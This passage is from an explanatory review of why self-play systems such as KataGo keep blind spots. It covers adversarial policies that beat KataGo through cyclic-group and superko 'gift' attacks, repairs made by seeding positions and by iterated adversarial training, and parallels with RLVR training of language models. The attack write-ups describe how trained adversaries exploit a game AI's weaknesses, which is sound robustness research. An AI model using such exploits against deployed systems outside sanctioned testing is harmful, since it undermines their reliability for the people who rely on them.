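Tseng and colleagues also found an error that does not involve loops of stones. They started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. The resulting adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 playouts per move. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

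The error depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that repeats an earlier whole-board position. KataGo plays a move that lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, so it is illegal, and a dead adversary group comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues point out that the sacrifice would gain KataGo nothing even without superko. They also note that the network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. That input presumably helps little when KataGo gives up the stones, because the illegal recapture is still two moves away.

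Wu examined the network's raw predictions and described a blind spot two or three moves long in both the policy and the value output. Changing the superko rule in these positions did not change the predictions. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule matters in only a tiny fraction of positions. The same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where the stones were played in a different order and the sacrifice is harmless.

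Suppose the shape is harmless in 999 cases out of 1,000, with a value of 1 for the player who sacrifices, and disastrous in the other, with a value of −1. A network that ignores the order of moves minimizes its mean squared error by predicting the average, 0.998, the same value as for position X. Learning the exception perfectly could reduce that error by no more than 0.004. The wrong prediction could persist even if every game in the exceptional position ended correctly, because the network makes the same prediction for all 1,000 cases. Position X, by contrast, kept its wrong value because the program seldom played the refutation.

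A common shape with a rare exception therefore causes a problem beyond simple neglect of a move. The search can correct neglect with one playout and a correct evaluation. In the gift position, it can try the right reply and still get a misleading value until it has read past the illegal recapture. The policy's low ratings for moves along the way delay this. Once the search has read that far, it can correct the mistake, and larger searches overcome the gift error more easily than the cyclic one.

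The network's design is unlikely to have caused the weakness. After Wu added such positions to KataGo's training, a later network with the same design lost none of 200 games to this adversary at 512 playouts. The weakness is probably also older than the network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Wu found that some earlier networks misjudged the same positions, even though the adversary did poorly against them.

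### Opening books for small boards

The most direct sign of neglected moves comes from the opening books KataGo has computed for small boards, which are trees of positions with the program's evaluations. To expand a position, KataGo bans every move already in the book at that point, runs a full search, and adds the best move it finds. It then bans that move too and runs a quicker search to estimate the value of the remaining moves. On the 7 × 7 board, the full search used about 15,000 playouts and the quicker one about 7,500. For the 9 × 9 books, KataGo used up to 500,000 playouts at a time and also searched again without the moves it had favoured.

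In the three-move example, banning A makes the search try C much sooner. If the search rescales the remaining priors to sum to 1, B has 0.99 and C has 0.01. C then gets its first playout after about 100 others, instead of at playout 998. If the network wrongly evaluates C at 0.40, the second playout comes after about 670 instead of 78,000. Once B is also in the book, the next search gives all its playouts to C and can find a good continuation that raises C's value.

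How often this changed KataGo's evaluations depended heavily on board size. On 7 × 7, the main lines over the first five to seven moves stayed almost the same while the book grew fiftyfold, and the corrections affected only side variations or positions with other good moves. On 8 × 8, KataGo's evaluations changed several times among hundreds of important variations in the first five to ten moves. A move it had rated as losing turned out to be as good as any, and a line that had looked drawn after millions of playouts turned out to be lost. An update in February 2026 made the 9 × 9 books about 70% larger and resolved "various blind spots and missed lines". Some lines several moves into the game changed from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse.

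Banning moves changes what the search examines without changing the network's weights. If a search with banned moves finds a strong move that an ordinary search missed, the network could evaluate that move correctly, at least after some reading, but the ordinary search had given it too few playouts. The attacks and the puzzles discussed below do not separate the network's evaluation from the allocation of playouts as cleanly. According to KataGo's own account, the method forces the search to look properly at moves it would normally examine only shallowly, and was extremely effective at correcting blind spots within the book.

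The books are weaker evidence about how those moves came to be neglected. A good move can have a low prior because self-play drove the prior down with targets of zero, because the move resembles others that are usually bad, or because the position rarely came up. Distinguishing these causes would require the move's prior in earlier networks and the visit counts from training searches, which the books do not contain.

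An evaluation can also be overturned without the discovery of a neglected move, because growing the tree adds depth and a familiar move can change value once KataGo reads further. Wu and other contributors directed extra analysis at difficult refutations and at lines from earlier human work. The 9 × 9 books also rely on a network trained for about three more months on that board, because KataGo's normal networks had struggled with many variations. Better evaluation and wider search therefore both contributed, but the published account does not show how much each did. Nobody has solved 9 × 9 Go, so it is also unclear how close the corrected values are to the true ones.

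### Puzzles with exact solutions

Endgame puzzles avoid that last difficulty. Husna and Müller used a solver that splits a late Go position into independent regions and computes the exact result. They started with 22 published problems in which White moves next and can win by half a point, along with a version of each modified to separate the regions clearly. They then added positions from perfectly played continuations and a larger set derived from one of the problems. The table shows the share of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs, for a small early network and a much stronger recent one.

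| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 playouts | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from one problem's variants | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. The strong network, with 500 playouts per move, kept its win in 90.8% of full games against the solver from the perfect-game positions.

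On the original problems, the strong network without search did better than the weak one with 100 playouts. Even with 102,400 playouts, the weak network reached only about 60% on the two hard sets, roughly the same as the strong network without search. We would expect this if a poor prior wastes much of the search, but the networks also differ in how well they evaluate positions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neglect.

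The strong network's results are harder to explain by neglect. Its success rate rose with more playouts at first, then began to fall. In one modified problem, KataGo started choosing the winning move P9 at about 1,600 playouts, then switched to the losing move C5 in deeper searches. Its estimates of the losing moves' winning chances stayed high throughout. If a winning move's only problem is a low prior, more playouts will eventually lead the search to choose it, but here the extra playouts went to a move that KataGo had misjudged.

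Husna and Müller suspect that the network has not learned the relative values of certain endgame moves and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. Some of their other results are consistent with this. In 125 of the perfect-game positions, the solver could identify moves that were better than all others by a stricter local measure. The strong network with 100 playouts found a winning move in 97.6% of these positions, but one of the best moves in only 85%. Losing a fraction of a point rarely decides an ordinary self-play game, so training may do little to teach the network the difference. Wrong evaluation best explains the errors, which occur in composed positions that self-play seldom reaches.

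### Ladders and Nim

Some failures would be hard to avoid even with a search that tried every move. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones, and each player has only one sensible move at every turn. A search has few alternatives to miss, but the chase can run for dozens of moves, and its outcome may depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, report that Go programs misread ladders even with thousands of playouts per move. KataGo uses separate code to read ladders and gives the answer to the network as an input. This kind of remedy works only for weaknesses that the programmers already know about.

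Nim is a starker case. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses against correct play if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Adding one counter to any one of these heaps makes the position a win for that player. A network that leaves out one heap therefore can't determine who is winning, whereas most of a Go board is usually enough to give a good idea of the score.

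Zhou and Riis found in *Impartial Games* that AlphaZero-style programs could learn Nim on small boards, but that progress slowed dramatically as the boards grew. They link this to noise in game results and to the known difficulty neural networks have learning parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Even a simple network can represent parity if someone sets its weights by hand, so the difficulty lies in finding such weights through training. The search loop may add to the problem, because a network that can't evaluate positions gives the search little useful guidance. But if a network also fails when it learns from correct answers, neglected moves aren't needed to explain the failure. In Go, by contrast, networks have learned to evaluate at least some of the cyclic and gift positions once training included them.

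### An experiment on the loop itself

None of these studies isolates the loop's effect by experiment. The attack studies varied the opponent, the positions or the type of network, while the books and puzzles were used to test networks that had already finished training. To show that the loop sustains an error, an experiment would have to vary whether the search tries neglected moves during training, while keeping the positions reached, the network and the amount of computation the same.

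Using a small board would keep the compute for this experiment manageable. Researchers could take a trained 7 × 7 network, select a few hundred positions with one clearly best move, and adjust the network until it gave those moves a prior of about 0.0001 while its value output stayed accurate. They would then resume self-play in four versions. The first would use the normal root noise, and the second would use none. The third would also have no noise, but would guarantee a few dozen playouts to some low-prior moves chosen at random. The other versions would get the same number of extra playouts on ordinary moves. The choice of which move to play would ignore the guaranteed playouts, so that all versions reached similar positions. The fourth version, also without noise, would leave unvisited moves out of the policy loss, to test whether the targets of zero matter.

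If the loop sustains the error, the low priors should persist without noise and recover when the search is forced to try the moves. With normal noise, they should recover quickly in positions that recur as roots. If the priors recover in every version, training on other positions is enough to repair them through the shared weights. Repeating the experiment with both low priors and a wrong value output would show how much harder the combined error is to remove. An artificial error might be easier to correct than one that grew over millions of games, so a quick recovery should be interpreted with some caution.

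The experiment would test whether the loop can keep an error in place, but it would not show where KataGo's existing errors came from. Researchers could start investigating their origin with less work by using the project's archive of past networks. They could take the moves that the 9 × 9 books had missed and trace their priors back through the archive. If a move's prior was once reasonably high, fell while the network undervalued the resulting position, and stayed low after that evaluation had improved, the move would be a strong candidate for an error that the loop preserved.

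## Can the loop be broken by supplying positions from outside?

Nobody has published such an experiment, but KataGo's developers have repaired many of its errors by having it play from positions that people chose. Each repair is an informal test of what caused the error. If a network learns a missed move from these games with its design and training rules unchanged, it had the capacity to learn the move but lacked the experience. If the error persists, or returns in a slightly different form, a lack of practice in that one position can't be the whole explanation.

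### What a supplied position changes

A seeded position is a starting position that someone supplies for a self-play game. The program then plays both sides as usual and learns from its own searches and the game's result, so nobody has to supply the correct move.

In the three-move example, two of the network's estimates for the best move, C, can be wrong at once. Its prior is only 0.001, and its estimated value is 0.40 when its true value is 0.80. Which error a seeded game can correct depends on where the game starts.

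If the games start from the position just before C, the program searches that position from the root every time. Root noise gives C a first playout in about one full search in ten. But while the evaluation is wrong, the search soon stops exploring C, and KataGo's pruning reduces C's policy target to zero.

If the games start just after C, the player who made that move wins about nine in ten of them, and the value output learns the correct 0.80. These games begin one move too late to provide a policy target for C itself. But the next time noise gives C a playout, the search keeps giving it more. By the earlier estimate, C's average target then rises from zero to about 0.055. A reliable repair therefore needs games from both positions.

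Seeding can also expose a neglected follow-up such as D, the move that made C good in the earlier example. In games that start after C, the position where D is available is one move away, so it often becomes a root. KataGo runs a full search on a quarter of its turns, and about one in ten of those searches would try D. If a hundred games reached the position, D would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one playout.

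### The hardest problem in Go

The largest published test of seeding used problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go, and an early choice can decide a fight 100 moves later. Wu writes in his post for Jane Street that earlier programs, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

In 2019, Wu took the strongest network from KataGo's main run and trained it for one more week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the games started from positions in the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games to keep the network good at normal play. A sixth of the problem games began at the problem's first position. The rest began at random points in variations from human analysis, or in lines that KataGo had come to prefer during the first few days of that week. KataGo received only the positions, without the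 analysts' preferred moves or evaluations.

Wu also adjusted the compensation points in each game to make the starting position even by KataGo's current estimate, with a little random variation. This made a single point likely to decide the game, which is rare in ordinary self-play.

KataGo's preferred line kept changing during the week, often between variations that people already knew. It rediscovered the "guzumi" only in the last few days. Human analysts had found this very strange move earlier and believed it was part of the best line. By the end, KataGo's play responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It confirmed most of the surprising human discoveries and suggested three new moves along the main line. With these moves, its estimate changed from Black winning by three points to White winning by one or two.

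By the end of the week, the network could find many of these moves that it had been unable to find at the start. Its design had not changed, so a lack of capacity was not what had kept it from finding them. The three new moves also show that ordinary exploration can find something people have missed, at least in positions that keep coming up. But in some lines KataGo's estimates were still far from those it reached after playing the line out, and in others it still needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

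It is harder to tell whether the network lacked experience of the positions or of particular moves. Wu took seeds from human solutions, so from early in the week some games presumably started after the guzumi had been played. If so, the network needed days of such games before it preferred the move. We would expect this delay if it had to correct its evaluation of the resulting position before it could raise the move's prior. But it may also have had to learn to evaluate other fights on the board before it could judge the guzumi correctly, and Wu does not report how the move's prior and value changed from day to day.

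Wu did not test a version in which every problem game starts at the first position. That would give the program plenty of practice there, but it would have to discover strange moves through noise and search. If it learned the guzumi about as quickly as in Wu's run, a lack of practice would explain the original error. If it settled on a worse line and stayed there, neglect would be a much stronger explanation. Wu calls his run informal. He also halved the window of past data and gave extra weight to positions where the search disagreed with the network, so the seeds may not fully explain the result.

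A volunteer continued the work on two consumer graphics cards for 11 months. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, by Friday9i, describes a cycle in which Thomas Redecker, an expert on the problem, looked for weaknesses in each new network and supplied positions around them. KataGo played from those positions until it played them well, and Redecker then found new weaknesses. For example, a network from December 2020 already played the guzumi early, as the analysts recommended. But according to the website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, the network still fell for a trick involving three kos if Black delayed the guzumi, so KataGo trained more on that position.

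By February 2022 this effort had produced a main line of 205 moves that White wins by one point, or by two under a different assumption about how the position arose. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 reports that KataGo found the line in less than four months and kept it for seven more, despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. The site still warns that everyone may have overlooked a crucial move. The line could have stopped changing because it is correct, or because training reached a stable fixed point that contains an error. The attempts to encourage exploration make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

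### Hints and game records

In 2020, KataGo's developers applied the same idea to ordinary play. The release notes for *Experimental Neural Nets* describe networks for which 5% to 10% of the data came from games involving outside positions, including some from human games. Some of the outside positions were "hint" positions, in which a possibly good but unexpected move was guaranteed extra noise and a deeper search. The program still generated all the training data through self-play.

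A hint directly addresses a low prior. If it raised C's prior to 0.10, C would get about 16 of 800 playouts even if the network kept rating it at 0.40, and most of the playouts if the network rated it correctly. A hint would do much less for D, which the search would reach only below the root. A game that starts after C addresses the wrong evaluation instead. Comparing the two treatments on the same missed moves could show which fault mattered more. The 2020 networks received both treatments, so we can't tell from their results how much each one contributed. However, the developers released intermediate networks so that users could see how each kind of outside data had changed the priors and evaluations in particular positions.

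According to the release notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones against other KataGo networks. They may have had to use some of their capacity on shapes that seldom occur when KataGo plays itself. As in the gating matches, a network that has learned such a shape has few chances to apply that knowledge, and it has had less training on the positions that decide the match. Fixing a blind spot could therefore lower a program's rating against related programs while making it safer against other opponents. The developers hoped for better results against other opponents but had not yet tested this.

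By June 2021, seeding was routine. Wu, posting as lightvector, asked forum users for records of joseki that KataGo misplayed. Every month or so, he would have KataGo start games from various positions in such records. If a record contained a good move that KataGo had been missing, and KataGo rated the move well after playing it out, training would teach it to the network. Wu said "you can fix blind spots this way".

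The condition that KataGo must come to rate the move well protects the program from bad human suggestions, but the method can fail on a good move if KataGo misplays the positions that follow. Wu noted that version 1.9.1, which by default added some root noise when users analysed a game, could find some of the missed joseki moves without any retraining. The network's evaluation of those moves must have been good enough, so the errors evidently arose because the ordinary search had neglected them. Wu still wanted to train on these moves because they showed where KataGo lacked experience.

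### The flying dagger

Mi Yuting's flying dagger is an exceptionally complicated joseki that follows an invasion of the corner. Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote in *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021) that some of its lines are very difficult for Go programs, or even blind spots, "if trained without aid". KataGo's developers trained the program on positions constructed for this joseki.

Tseng and colleagues later trained their transformer on its own games, without those positions. *Vision transformer*, a page on their project's website, describes two games between the transformer and Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. In the first, Li started the flying dagger at move 8. The transformer used 65,536 playouts per move, but according to KataGo it made several small errors, then larger ones at moves 34, 36 and 38. Li had a considerable advantage by move 61 and won. He agreed to avoid the pattern in the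 second game. The transformer offered it at move 11, but Li declined, and the transformer won by four points.

These games form a rough natural experiment. Only KataGo received the special positions, and the known weakness seems to have appeared in the transformer. Since the two programs have different kinds of networks and learned from separate games, the weakness probably isn't specific to convolutional networks. Programs may not learn the joseki well through self-play from the empty board.

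But the comparison is a weak test of the loop. The transformer had far less training than KataGo's main networks and was weaker with the same number of playouts. Any weaker player would be likely to go wrong in a joseki full of traps, even if its search tried every important move. The evidence also comes from a single game, and KataGo, which had trained on the joseki, judged the mistakes. The page gives no priors for the moves the transformer missed.

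A better test would continue the transformer's training twice from the same weights. One copy would play extra games from KataGo's flying dagger positions, and the other would play the same number from other opening positions. If only the first copy improved, the flying dagger positions would be the likely cause. The priors and values the transformer gave the missed moves during training would then help show whether it had neglected good moves or tried them and misjudged the results.

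### Cyclic groups after the repair

Since December 2022, KataGo's main run has also started a small share of its games from positions based on the cyclic attack, in which an adversary captures a large group that forms a loop. Wu began with hand-written positions in 0.08% of games. Tseng and colleagues report that the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples.

The seed positions worked against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. The unrepaired network had lost every game under the same condition. This kind of network can therefore learn to evaluate many cyclic positions correctly.

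The researchers then continued training the adversary against the repaired networks. *Positional adversarial training* gives the later results.

| KataGo network | KataGo's playouts per move | Won by the retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The table shows that each repair left a closely related weakness. The adversary that beat the May 2023 network captured a loop at the middle of one side of the board, while the loop in the original attack tended to be in a corner. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training, and the next successful attack used a larger loop. The second row rests on only 40 games, and the adversary was trained differently for each network, so the table does not show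 that KataGo became easier to beat over time.

People can exploit the remaining weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attack with the larger loop and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 playouts per move after two failed attempts. He had needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce an earlier variant against a search of 512 playouts.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, in which they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This takes more games than starting from chosen positions, but it doesn't require anyone to know which positions matter.

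With 256 playouts of search, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with. But the final adversary beat the final KataGo in 42% of games at 65,536 playouts, after training that took 26% as much computation as KataGo's. A new adversary, trained without ever playing the intermediate versions, learned another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 playouts, though only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made some attacks harder but had not removed the underlying weakness.

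### Why repairs stay local

A seeded position directly corrects the network's outputs only in the games that follow from it. Its effect on other positions depends on how the correction generalises. Training rewards the network for predicting the seeded games well, which it can do by learning that a certain loop in a certain place is in danger, without learning a general rule for counting a loop's liberties. Tseng and colleagues found that the successful attacks varied in the size and position of the loop, and especially in the shape of the stones inside it. These differences barely matter to a human defender, but what KataGo had learned about one variant did not transfer smoothly to the next.

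In the iterated defence, KataGo learned many examples without learning the whole class. Forgetting doesn't explain why the defence failed, because the training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, and the final version could still beat all the earlier adversaries.

Self-play is then unlikely to extend the repair to other positions. If the network learns a refutation in one position from seeded games but does not generalize it to a similar one, the second position keeps its wrong value, as position X did in the earlier example, until an outside opponent finds the error.

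Finding the next error can also take more computation than repairing it. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to produce many different attacks with less computation, and networks that learn more from each attack.

Heavy seeding can make a network worse at positions the extra training leaves out. The network used for the 9 × 9 opening books had its extra training only on that board size, and according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it lost the ability to evaluate other sizes accurately. The 30% of ordinary games in Wu's problem 120 run guarded against this kind of loss.

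### Restarting from the program's own positions

Someone has to notice an error before supplying a position that exposes it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, by Trudeau and Bowling, tests AlphaZero variants based on Go-Exploit, a method that takes starting positions automatically from an archive. Each game starts from either the normal initial position or a random position in the archive. In two versions, the archive holds positions that occurred in games. In two others, it holds positions that came up in a search, including ones that no game reached.

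Archiving search positions could weaken the trap. In AlphaZero, a single playout through C that returns a poor evaluation has almost no further effect. Go-Exploit could later start a game from the position after C and learn from the result. Positions deeper in the tree could also become roots, where D would benefit from noise. But this would rarely happen for any particular move. If one search in ten gave C a single playout, and each search added 800 positions to the archive, the position after C would be only about one in 8,000 of them. If a move never received a playout, the position after it would never enter the archive this way.

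Trudeau and Bowling trained 30 networks for each version and matched them against AlphaZero networks with the same number of learning steps. In 9 × 9 Go, the Go-Exploit versions scored 75% to 80% a third of the way through training and 64% to 67% at the end. In Connect Four they scored 59% to 64% at the end. KataGo's methods of varying its games helped AlphaZero slightly in Connect Four, but much less than Go-Exploit did.

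On 9 × 9, AlphaZero eventually reached a similar level against a fixed reference opponent, so the method's main benefit was faster learning. The method also finished more games per learning step, which could again account for part of the gain. The study did not test whether the method recovered neglected moves. Its archive contains only positions that the program's own play or search has reached, so it could still lack those that arise in an attack by an unfamiliar opponent.

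### Training without visit counts

Another approach is to remove the policy target altogether. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, train a network that outputs only a value. There is no policy prior and no tree search during training. For each position s, the program evaluates the position after every legal move and trains the value of s towards

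y(s) = max over all moves a of [R(s, a) − γ V(s′)],

where s′ is the position after the move, R is the reward if the game ends there, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The minus sign is there because V(s′) is from the opponent's point of view. Usually the program plays the move with the highest value, but with a fixed probability, ε, it plays a random one.

This program evaluates every legal move, so a low prior can't exclude one. If the network rates moves A, B and C at 0.55, 0.50 and 0.80, and γ is 1, the target is 0.80 and the program normally plays C. The method is feasible because it looks only one move ahead. Even an empty 19 × 19 board would need just 362 evaluations, fewer than the 800 playouts of an AlphaZero training search.

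A wrong evaluation can still sustain itself. If the network rates C at 0.40, the target is A's value of 0.55, and the program plays C only by chance. In the 9 × 9 Go experiments ε was 0.15, so with 82 legal moves the program would choose C at random about once in 550 visits to the position. An overrated move is easier to correct than an underrated one, because the program plays the overrated move and can learn from the positions that follow. Value iteration therefore removes the loop that runs through the policy prior but keeps the one between values and the positions the program reaches.

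The results are promising on small games. Boige and colleagues used exact solvers to check their program's learned values in Connect Four and in Hex on a 7 × 7 board, and found smaller errors than AlphaZero's in both. They also matched the program, looking only one move ahead, against AlphaZero with 512 playouts. On a scale from −1 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. An exact solver is a useful opponent for finding blind spots because it exploits every mistake that changes the result. In Hex, the program made fewer such mistakes than AlphaZero did at any search budget tested.

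These experiments do not isolate the effect of removing the policy. The program also made random moves 30% of the time in the two small games, which would have exposed it to many unusual positions, and it learned values from the next position, whereas AlphaZero learned them from the final result. In 9 × 9 Go, it was less competitive without a deeper search, and with one-move lookahead it was weaker than an AlphaZero-style program from the MiniZero project using 200 playouts. The MiniZero program became stronger when the researchers used their values in its search and kept its original policy. They have not tested the method on 19 × 19 Go, and they acknowledge that random moves may miss strategies that only a few precise moves reveal.

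Tseng and colleagues suggest other training methods that might discover cyclic attacks automatically. PSRO trains a growing population of players, each against a mixture of the earlier ones. DeepNash approximates an equilibrium strategy and has learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, without search. Nobody has reported using either method to train a program on full-size Go and then attacking that program.

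For games with many legal moves, Boige and colleagues propose evaluating only a sample of the moves and using a learned policy to choose the promising ones. This would save computation, but it could also lead the program to neglect some moves again. To avoid that, the program would have to keep sampling every move at some minimum rate, however low the move's prior became.

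## Does the same loop appear outside board games?

Developers also train language models on the models' own successful output. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In the language-model version of expert iteration, the model writes many solutions to each problem, a program keeps those that end in the right answer, the model trains on the kept solutions, and the cycle repeats. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, is an early example. When the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the right answer as a hint, similar to the hints KataGo's developers used, and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer.

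Most recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model again writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks each one against an answer key or with software tests. Training then makes the solutions that passed more likely and usually makes the ones that failed less likely.

### How the two loops correspond

| Part of the loop | Game program | Language model |
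|---|---|---|
| What the policy rates | Legal moves | Next tokens, and through them whole solutions |
| How training tries alternatives | Tree search with PUCT | Random samples from the policy |
| What judges them | The network's value estimate, later the game result | An answer key or software tests |
| What the policy learns from | Visit shares | The correct samples, or all samples weighted by reward |
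| What can go missing | A neglected move | A solution the model almost never starts |

Random sampling has no sharp cutoff below which a solution is never found. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 16 samples misses it with a probability of 0.999^16, or 98.4%. That still leaves some chance of finding it, whereas a tree search without noise would never reach a move with that prior in 800 playouts.

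Neglected moves in Go face a second obstacle, a wrong first evaluation. The outside check removes this obstacle too, because an answer key gives C its full reward the first time the model writes it.

Other differences make exploration harder. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that language offers vastly more possible actions than Go, and that RLVR starts from a model already trained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play. The model needs this earlier training to earn rewards, because random text would almost never solve a problem. But it also means that samples far from what the model usually writes are likely to be nonsense, so the model is rarely rewarded for exploring.

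The size of the space is also one reason tree search has been hard to transfer to language models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang explains that a language model will hardly ever sample the same continuation twice. PUCT's exploration bonus, which depends on visit counts, is of little use if nearly every count is 0 or 1. Jang also suspects that PUCT would favour thoughts that are obviously correct but do not help solve the problem. Without search, training rewards or penalises a whole solution at once, while search in Go provides a separate target for every move.

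Formal mathematics suits search better, because a program can check each step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, trains a language model on proofs that an AlphaZero-style search has found and a proof checker has verified. The search could still leave a useful step untried if the model gave it a very low prior, as can happen with a move in Go, although the checker would never accept a false proof.

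### What training does to a rare solution

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats each whole solution as a single choice with its own logit. Solution A is correct and has a probability of 0.599, solution B is wrong and has 0.4, and solution C is correct and has 0.001. The effect on C depends on the training method.

If a program keeps only the correct samples, C makes up one in 600 of them on average, which is its share of the correct probability. Training on a large enough collection would remove B and raise the probabilities of A and C by the same factor, so filtering doesn't favour A over C on average. But a single batch of 16 usually contains no C, which makes C's target zero, so a model that copied one batch exactly would probably stop producing C.

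Reinforcement learning does favour A. In its simplest form, the expected change in a solution's logit is proportional to

P(a) · (r(a) − J),

where r(a) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and J is the average reward, here 0.6. The push on A is 0.599 × 0.4, or about 0.24, and the push on C is only 0.0004. Both are correct, but the model writes A 599 times as often and so reinforces it 599 times as strongly. At first, C's probability even falls, because A's rising logit takes more probability from C than B's falling logit gives back. The pushes die out as J approaches 1, and nothing then restores C.

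Many RLVR programs use a group-relative method called GRPO, which compares each sample with the others for the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the weight on sample i as

(rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of 16 samples is correct, its weight is about 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the problem contributes no reward-driven update. Cai and colleagues call this a blind spot of the method, since the problems beyond the model's reach are the ones that teach it nothing. When C is the only correct solution, 98.4% of groups are wasted in this way.

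GRPO also makes no update when every sample in a group succeeds. If the model always solved a problem with A, GRPO would not change C's logit on that problem, though training on other problems could. AlphaZero would record a target of zero for C and keep lowering C's prior.

### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.001, that chance is 0.1% for one attempt, 23% for 256 and 64% for 1,024. Training that only makes known solutions more likely should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k about the same at large k. If the model learned to solve new problems, pass@k should rise at every k.

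Yue and colleagues compared published RLVR models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models included LLaMA-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

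They also ran their own training with GRPO. On 821 test problems, the result was as follows.

| Qwen2.5-7B | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was similar in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

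On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved 19, all of which were among the 23 its base model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of RLVR-trained models comes from their base models and stays within those models' limits. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

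Some of the paper's results don't fully support its conclusion. In a comparison of six RLVR algorithms after shorter runs, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model, which solved 69.1% of the test problems with 256 attempts at each. In one range of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed. A model can also gain new abilities without raising its overall score if it loses others at the same time.

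ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer using several techniques to maintain exploration, claimed in its title to expand "reasoning boundaries". Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) examined its models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. Four of the team had also worked on ProRL. With up to 16,384 samples per question, the second version of the model solved 48 questions that its base model had not, and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

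Some of the losses and gains are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses suggests that ProRL narrowed the set of questions the model could solve. Some gains also look real, because in three kinds of puzzle an earlier ProRL model kept its advantage up to the largest number of samples tested.

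The size of an improvement at one attempt is weak evidence of whether training let a model solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the original and the trained model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting legs, ProRL raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024.

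### Gains that the losses conceal

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, but that most of its updates then go to problems they can already solve. If one of eight samples is correct, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. But it can concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and so harm its performance on other problems.

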